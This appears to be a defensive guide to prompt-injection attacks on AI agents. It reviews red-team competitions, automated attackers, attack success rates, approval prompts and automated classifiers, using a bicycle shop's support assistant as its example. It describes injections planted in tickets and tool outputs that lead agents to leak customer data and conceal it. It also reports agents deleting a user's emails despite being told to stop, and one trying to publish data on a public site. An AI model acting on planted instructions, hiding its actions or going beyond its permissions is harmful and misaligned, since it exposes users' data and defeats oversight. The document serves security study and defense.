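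Static tests are still easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing two versions of the same system. Reflection ran one using a single fixed text from AgentDojo, with and without a short policy in its harness's prompt telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data. The policy cut the attack's success rate against Beam from 3.1% to 0.3% of runs, and against the weakest model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. The effect on ordinary tasks was small and inconsistent. A similar warning helped much less in Lan and colleagues' experiments, and Reflection limits its own claim to this one attack. The shop could use a static test to confirm that a new system prompt hasn't made things worse, but not to estimate what a determined attacker would achieve.

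### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan pays people to invent adaptive attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design the 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents with ordinary business or household tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen.

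Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point where their text would appear. They knew which harmful action they had to cause, and they saw the agent's response after each try. Gray Swan hid the models' names to keep participants from concentrating on a particular company's models.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of the planted text or the action. A program checked the action, and a model then checked the reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

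The secrecy condition is realistic because most users read only the agent's final reply, but it lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of cases, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. At the shop, an admission in the closing note would come too late to stop a theft, so the shop should count harmful actions whether or not the agent admits to them. For these two models, that rate is roughly two to four times the published one.

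The same data can also yield very different percentages, depending on what the successes are divided by:

| Measure | Result in the competition |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.2% |
| Successes per attempt that a participant submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Successes per attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 of 37, or 35% |
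| Scenarios with at least one success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 of 37, or 100% |

The last two rows leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round. The rate per attempt helps estimate the harm from an injection that an agent happens to encounter. The share of scenarios broken is more relevant when someone is deliberately working on one target. Both are called "attack success rate", so a reader has to check which one a report means.

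Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for a single planted text, because real attackers usually know less about the agent. This reasoning is fair about the participants' information but less so about their skill, since anyone could enter and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The average therefore includes many clumsy attempts. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

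After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful texts on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop collected attacks by practising on a weak model, it could easily and wrongly conclude that a stronger one was safe. Some texts also failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally worked on, so one run per text is not enough.

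### Later rounds

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because attackers change their methods. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The Beam report lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and says that Reflection has entered Beam in a further three-week contest against agents in working products.

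Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a benchmark that it replays on new models. This falls between a static and an adaptive test, because people devised the attacks adaptively, but against other models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July, in which the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

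By September the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for all 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. Scores from the two editions are not comparable, even for the same model, because the new edition included more attacks and scenarios, and Gray Swan ran some Claude models with safety filters that pass certain requests to an older model.

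Anthropic also reports an adaptive test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. On the replayed benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios had succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Shade succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts and broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once. These figures are for the model without Anthropic's specialised injection checks, which reduced the broken scenarios to 18.

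The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did much better against Shade, which succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios. Sonnet 5 had done worse than Opus 5 on the July benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is that Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models, and what Shade learned may work better on some of their successors than on others. The tests also covered different kinds of work. A model's rank on one test is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, and the shop should give most weight to results for agents that, like its own, use ordinary business tools.

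Beam's results fit the same pattern. Gray Swan took 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, chose places where an outsider could have written text, and let Shade try up to 200 attacks in each place. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection reports that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Reflection also says comparisons between companies are unreliable because Shade was trained on Claude.

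### Google DeepMind's automated attacker

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test with a more persistent attacker. They built 100 scenarios from 249 invented tools in 53 areas, such as travel, banking and tutoring. In each scenario, the user's task needs tools from one area, and the attacker wants the agent to take one specific action in an unrelated area. In the published example, the agent is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings. The planted text is in the last tool output the task requires. The attack succeeds only if the agent's next step calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

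The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can try 20 texts per scenario, for 320 queries in all, and the scenario counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. After each try, the agent sees what the target did and a score for how close it came to the attacker's goal. The agents share notes and can look up the best texts so far.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. When Argon also ran the attack, it resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 queries and in 66% over the full 320. Three open-weight models resisted in only about 1% of scenarios, although they had almost never followed the fixed text when Reflection tested them with it in 949 runs each.

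| Target model | Runs in which Reflection's fixed text succeeded | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
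| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |

The two tests differ in more than the attacker. Reflection's runs used a harmful goal, such as forwarding a security code, and its percentages are of runs, not scenarios. Still, the gap is so wide that a near-zero score against static attacks isn't evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker.

The results also depend on how good the attacker is. When Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted it in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have reported a perfect score. Argon was the strongest attacker, and it also scored far higher than the other four models on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the two abilities are linked, though five models are too few to establish this. If they are right, a model's resistance score will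 become less reassuring as stronger attackers appear, even if the model doesn't change.

Several features of the study could make real agents look more vulnerable than they are. The attacker's goals were harmless, so a model that would have refused to steal a password had no reason to refuse them. The researchers chose such goals to measure whether a model keeps to the user's instructions separately from whether it recognises a harmful act. They also turned off the defenses that Google runs outside its Gemini models. The attacker could query the exact target hundreds of times and learn how close each try had come, which few outsiders could do with a company's private agent.

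A smaller experiment kept Google's outer defenses on. The researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. A version of their attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of them (7.5%) within 25 queries. That is far below the 97% in the table, but the attacker was weaker, had far fewer queries, and faced different scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the defenses.

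Testing with harmless goals is less of a limitation for the shop than it might be for a bank, because a thief would need only actions that the shop's assistant takes every day. For an agent like this, a test of whether the model will take an ordinary action that its user didn't request is fairly close to the real problem.

### How much the wording matters

Rahman and Kim measured how much the success rate varies when the attacker's goal stays the same and only the wording changes. They gave their agent a made-up secret, a rule that the secret could go to only one trusted server, and a web page to summarise. The agent took a single step, and its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no data left the computer.

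They began with ten kinds of openly worded attack, and GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 200 trials. They then wrote eight versions of one of these attacks, all aimed at the same leak, and ran each 20 times. GPT-4o leaked in 0% of trials with some versions and 100% with others, averaging 40%. Next, they paraphrased one of the most successful versions five ways and ran each paraphrase ten times. The rates again ranged from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. Five of the six models they tested leaked far more often with the reworded attacks than with the openly worded ones.

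The result of a benchmark that includes one wording of each attack therefore depends on which wordings its makers happened to choose, as well as on the model. The average success rate also understates what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can try several wordings and keep the best one. Rahman and Kim calculated that someone who tried one of the five paraphrases, chosen at random, would succeed 52% of the time. With two, the chance would be 82%, and with three, 96%.

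Inventing a new approach was much harder. The researchers wrote thirteen pages based on their own ideas, and none worked in 130 trials. When they changed details in a page that already worked, some of the variants still succeeded. This suggests that attackers can reuse a working text and save each other most of the effort by sharing it.

Rahman and Kim also ran the same 160 trials twice with identical settings and got 64 leaks (40%) the first time and 51 (32%) the second. The usual margin of error doesn't cover differences in wording, and it may understate differences between runs. If the success rate falls by a few points after the shop changes its system prompt, the shop should repeat the test before crediting the new prompt.

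GPT-4o and the five other models are old and mostly small, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The finding that success varies with wording will probably hold up better. The study also gives a reason to test a whole product instead of a model alone. When the researchers tried their successful texts on the ChatGPT website, using their own account and the same made-up secret, ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials. They couldn't see which part of the product had stopped the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed their successful attacks in commercial coding agents, most of those failed too.

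### From one attempt to many

The earlier example of a hundred planted tickets relied on a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the Gray Swan competition, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 78% chance in 300.

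The table compares the formula's predictions with published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one, ten and 100 attempts on that model, using attacks that the company rated very strong. The later figures come from Schneier and Anthropic.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
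|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade coding test | 9.3% | 200 | Over 99% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Shade coding test | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |

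The formula overestimates the chance of success in every row because p is an average over scenarios that differ. Suppose the shop receives ten types of ticket, and the assistant obeys planted text 5% of the time in one type and never in the other nine. The average is 0.5%, so the formula predicts a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tickets. An attacker who picks one type at random and sends 100 tickets of that type has only about a 10% chance, because the assistant never obeys planted text in nine of the ten types.

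If the attacker spreads the 100 tickets evenly over all ten types, ten tickets are of the vulnerable type and the chance of success is 40%, very close to the formula's result. An attacker who already knows which type is vulnerable and sends all 100 tickets of that type succeeds 99% of the time. The average rate is 0.5% in all three cases, so the difference comes mostly from what the attacker knows.

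An attacker who learns from failures can therefore do better than the formula predicts. In the DeepMind study, the attacker broke 13% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios in the first 150 queries. If queries had kept succeeding at the same rate, it would have broken about 26% by the 320th, but it broke 34%. The study used 100 scenarios, so part of this difference could be chance.

A second experiment by Kurakin and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the attacker learns. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target, Argon ran the attack, and the attacker started with no record of past successes. When the attacker couldn't save anything between scenarios, the target resisted all 150 queries in 35% of them. When the attacker could save successful approaches and reuse them in later scenarios, that figure fell to 5%.

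Differences between targets make the formula's estimate too high for an attacker who keeps trying one target without learning, while learning makes it too low. The shop should worry more about learning, because an attacker can do it without contacting the shop. If the attacker can guess which model the assistant uses, they can build a similar assistant, practise on it, and then file one ticket. Limiting tickets per sender would not stop this, though it would help against someone who practises on the shop itself. In defense of real systems, Anthropic notes that attackers rarely know the target's exact setup and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

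The formula also helps to interpret a test in which no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so after 300 failures the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts. For the 720 failed attempts on new Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test, the limit is about 0.4%.

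The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, which by the same rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. He accepts that developers' training against injection seems to make attacks much harder, but says 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

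### What the shop can test itself

The shop would struggle to reproduce the strongest attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most researchers keep their automated attackers private to prevent misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found, Prompt Siren, succeeded in only 2 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gray Swan has published its competition environment, but not most of the attack texts. The shop can therefore use published results from adaptive attacks to choose a model, and its own tests to look for mistakes in the assistant's setup.

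An outsider can write in three places (the ticket, the delivery note and the courier's page), so 300 attempts for each would take 900 runs. Thirty wordings with ten runs each would reveal more than one wording with 300 runs, because the success rate varied so much between wordings in Rahman and Kim's experiments. The shop should also vary the kind of ticket, because an average can hide one type on which the agent often fails. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool.

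The shop can also test its harness without relying on the model's judgment. A developer can replace the model with a short script that makes the calls a hijacked assistant would make, such as opening a second customer's record, emailing an address that isn't in the order, or fetching a page from an unknown site. This test assumes the model obeys planted instructions 100% of the time. It needs no planted text, and the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If the harness lets one of those calls through, the developer has found something to fix, however well the model scored.

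## Choosing which actions a person must approve

A harness can block calls that the bicycle shop never needs, such as opening a page on an unknown site. Other calls are sometimes legitimate, and a fixed rule can't separate those cases from the rest. A customer who has lost access to an old email account needs a reply at a new address, but a thief who wants that customer's details would write much the same ticket. For such cases, the shop can use an approval prompt, a request for an employee to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

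### Where a person can step in

If the assistant follows instructions planted in a ticket, it can open another customer's record and email it to a stranger within two more turns, probably in less than a minute. A person can step in at five points, but two come too late to stop the email.

| Point | What a person can see | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The agent's tools, access and standing rules | The attack, which the agent hasn't read yet |
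| At the plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Text the agent reads later, and details such as the recipient |
| At each action | One call, with its destination and data | How earlier steps led to it |
| At the final answer | The agent's own account of its work | Any action the account leaves out |
| Afterwards, in the logs | Every call the harness ran | Nothing the harness recorded, but the data has gone |

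A plan can reveal an attack only if the agent writes it after reading the planted text. An employee reviewing the plan might then question a step such as collecting several customers' records. A plan written earlier will look normal, and the planted text can still change what the agent does unless the harness holds the agent to the plan. Even if it does, a step such as "reply to the customer" doesn't show which address the agent will use.

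An agent's final answer is the easiest thing for a person to check, but it is also the least informative. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had hijacked, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered yes or unsure, and 2.7% described the attack correctly. In one task, the agent handled the person's email, leaked private information in a reply and deleted the evidence, and only 9.3% noticed anything wrong. Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly less often than the others.

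People spot an agent's mistakes more easily when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed every check. Participants readily spotted the failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. The study involved no attacks, but data theft by email resembles a silent defect because the customer still gets an answer and nothing fails.

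Logs are more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners and found that 74% review an agent's changes by hand and 67% look at its logs or reasoning. Checking afterwards suits code, which a developer can usually correct before releasing it. The shop can't take back an email, but it could use its logs to find which customers to warn and which gap to close before the next ticket.

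### The case for asking

Of the five points, only an approval prompt lets a person see the actual action while they can still stop it. The prompt also doesn't depend on the model, so even if an attacker finds wording that the model always obeys, the harness still pauses and shows the employee where the email is going. The employee may also know something that isn't in the context, such as that the shop never writes to couriers at private addresses.

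Anthropic now promotes automated review, but it writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its automated check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The harness has to enforce the pause for approval. An instruction to ask first is only text in the context, which the model may ignore and which planted text may contradict. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

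### How people answer prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% in March, but the two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of prompts, so the difference may not be a trend.

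A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they were clearly willing to object to some things. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap between that 39% and the 3% rejection rate for requests doesn't measure how much danger people overlook.

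A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code in a terminal had created a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions covered programs that can run any code.

Anthropic tested reviewers' attention in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

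The sample is large enough that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers protecting their own machines may therefore refuse more often than the testers did. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to judge, because Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

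Independent research supports the general pattern, known in the field as approval fatigue. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for the study said there was no way to go through all the requests.

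Fatigue also appears in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains. People tend to report disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so these counts don't measure how risky each habit is.

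Setting rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts without improving the decisions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action and refused about 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules for whether the assistant could always, never or only with permission spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

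This happened mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan later recruited extra people for the group that had only rules, so the comparison was no longer fully random. Some of the approvals may also reflect preference, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. But no task required private data, so a rule of "never" for that data would not have blocked any of them, and only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

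### A harmless-looking last step

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a theft if the approval prompt doesn't show where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user permits that tool and that recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is wrong because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

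Hossain and colleagues tested how much showing this history helps. They had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
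| The user's original limits and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them better may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. With the best version, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simplest one. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest versions.

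People refused unsafe requests far more often in this study and in Yan's than in Anthropic's:

| Study and type of prompt | What each person saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code prompts | One dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 prompts | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | 76% |
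| Yan, approval of every action | 18 requests, 7 of them beyond the task | 60% |

The studies differ in many ways, including the people involved and the actions they judged. But a person who sees a bad request every second or third time has good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main danger where violations are rare, as they are in ordinary work. The shop should therefore expect results closer to Anthropic's unless it reduces the number of prompts.

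These rates affect the chance of a theft because they determine how often nobody stops an action after the agent has followed planted text. In the earlier invented example, the assistant followed a planted ticket 5% of the time and got the data out in 80% of the cases that passed the shop's checks. With no check, each planted ticket would lead to a theft 4% of the time. A reviewer who refused 13.6% of bad requests would lower that to 3.5%, and one who refused 76% would lower it to 1%. A reviewer past the fiftieth prompt, who refused 5%, would lower it only to 3.8%.

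### When nobody is there to ask

An approval prompt only works if someone is there to answer it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default, so users have fewer chances to object. If Claude Code runs as a background process and its automated check keeps blocking it, Anthropic ends the run because there is no user to ask.

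OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that stay on all day, bring this choice to ordinary consumers. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they reached ChatGPT Plus on 2 December and can now sign in to websites through a password manager. A Dot comes with rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can write their own. Dots come back to the user only when they need attention or permission, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

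OpenAI limits what its Dots can do when nobody has asked them for anything. According to the company's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a Dot can then read connected sources and save private notes, but its tools can't directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. The user's own rules can't lift these limits. This is better than an approval prompt that nobody would see, because an attacker who plants text in an email has very few ways to get data out while the user sleeps.

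The notes remain a weakness because a false fact saved overnight could influence a task the next day, when the Dot can send email. Torres and colleagues tested similar memory attacks. As of late September, users couldn't view or edit a Dot's individual memories, so they had no easy way to find a false one. The launch coverage mentions no successful attack of this kind on a Dot, and OpenAI says its safeguards will pause or stop the work when they detect malicious instructions.

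Tasks that the user has assigned or scheduled carry more risk, since a Dot may use its browser and apps while the user is away. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature need the user's approval and a biometric check, but Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a Dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on a shop's website. The article suggests telling the Dot to get the user's approval of the exact wording and recipients of each message before sending it. This rule is sensible, but it fully protects the user only if software enforces it.

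When nobody answers an approval request, the safe default is for the agent to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this and also advises telling the user that the agent has paused. However, a user who returns to forty queued requests will be tempted to approve them all at once.

### Few prompts, with the evidence in them

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents. They found that current products often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer over which they had little or no control. A developer who builds an agent for one job can do better, because the harness can allow or block most actions without asking anyone.

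*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order of checks, in which the harness first refuses actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. The harness sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. To prevent data theft, it should also consider whether an outsider could read the result. Reading a record inside the shop is easy to allow if the harness limits which record the assistant can open. An email to a new address leaves the shop and can't be undone, so a person should approve it.

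Limiting what an agent can reach also reduces the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox properly blocks outbound traffic, because nobody checks the commands inside it.

The remaining prompts need enough information for a decision. The same survey found that most products show a raw command on a single line. For an outbound action, the harness should show:

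- the exact destination, and whether the shop or user has sent anything there before;
- the data that will leave, and which records or files it came from;
- the limit the user or operator set, in its original words;
- whether anyone can undo the action.

These facts should come from the harness's own records. The Hitchhiker's guide also suggests showing the agent's reason for acting, but a hijacked agent may give the attacker's reasons, and Ye and colleagues showed how persuasive invented reasoning can be to a model. The prompt should put any explanation from the agent below the facts and label it as the agent's. The harness must run exactly the action the person approved. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's software can run something other than what the user approved, so any change to the recipient or the contents should require a new decision.

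A warning works better when it interrupts people and they can easily check it. When Li and colleagues replaced the opening disclaimer with an alert that people had to acknowledge, the share who noticed something wrong rose from 8.6% to 25%. The share rose less in the email task, from 9.3% to 15%, and the researchers attribute this smaller rise to the effort of checking whether an email is genuine. The paper's tables suggest that about 20 people did that task with the alert, so 15% is about three people and the comparison is weak. Some participants who still missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the agent more.

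Refusing one action may not stop a hijacked agent, because agents look for other routes. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If a refused action might be theft, the shop's harness should end the run and pass the ticket to an employee. Otherwise the assistant could propose a reworded email to the same stranger, and the employee might approve it.

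### The support assistant's prompts per day

The shop's assistant currently acts without asking anyone for approval. Suppose it handles 120 tickets a day and each run makes four tool calls, the last of which sends an email, as in the wheel example. The table compares three policies, assuming that an employee spends 33 seconds on each approval prompt, the median for the best version in Hossain and colleagues' study.

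| Policy | Prompts per day | Employee's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 480 | About 4.4 hours |
| Ask before every email | 120 | About 66 minutes |
| Ask only about emails outside the harness's limits | 12 | About 7 minutes |

Requiring approval for every action would take more than half of an employee's working day, and the employee would pass the fiftieth prompt after about a dozen tickets. If the harness takes the recipient from the order and opens only that order's record, emails can't contain another customer's data. Requiring approval for every email would then add 108 prompts a day and catch almost nothing.

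The 12 remaining cases are invented but plausible. Five customers want a reply at a new address, four tickets require a question to a courier, and three need a message that none of the standard texts covers. For a new address, the prompt would show the address on the order, the one in the ticket, the details the email would reveal, and the fact that the new address came only from the ticket. None of this proves who wrote the ticket, so the employee could confirm the change by calling the phone number on the order, which takes longer than 33 seconds but is manageable five times a day. For a question to a courier, the harness could offer only the couriers' known addresses and include only the tracking number. Cases that arrive at night would wait until morning, and the customer would get a standard message saying an employee will reply.

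Attackers can try to bring back approval fatigue by hiding a malicious change-of-address request among a hundred harmless ones. The harness should cap the number of approval prompts per day, perhaps at 30, hold the rest and alert the manager, since a sudden rise is a warning sign.

Twelve prompts a day is about 3,000 in a working year, nearly all of them legitimate, so even a careful employee may stop reading them. The shop can check for this by copying Anthropic's method. Twice a week, the harness could add an invented request that the employee ought to refuse, such as an email containing a fictional customer's record, and log the answer without sending anything. If the employee refused the first 30, the shop could be fairly confident that he or she would wrongly approve fewer than 10% of such requests, by the same rule of thumb that applies to failed attacks. That would take 15 weeks, but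 a single approval in the first week would be reason enough not to rely on the prompt.

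## Replacing human approval with an automated check

A coding agent that works for hours can produce hundreds of approval prompts, and the people answering them stop reading them. Developers have therefore begun to hand most of these decisions to a second model. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic described its design on 25 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations set up to meet US health-privacy rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mode that OpenAI released for Codex in April.

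### The probe and the classifier

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. In Anthropic's design, a detector called a probe scans tool outputs before they enter the context. If an output looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to the user's request. The planted text still enters the context, so the warning helps only if the model follows it.

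A separate check, the classifier, judges actions before the harness runs them. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. The harness applies fixed rules. It runs most read-only actions and edits to the project's own files straight away, and it follows the user's rules for particular commands. It ignores the broadest permissions, such as one covering every Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
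2. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier. This is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and normally Sonnet 5 now. It gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and the new verdict replaces the old one.
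4. The harness runs the action or returns a refusal to the agent.

The classifier compares the action with a list of forbidden kinds of action and with the user's requests. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. By August, Anthropic had also listed sending code or secrets outside among the actions the classifier should never approve. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

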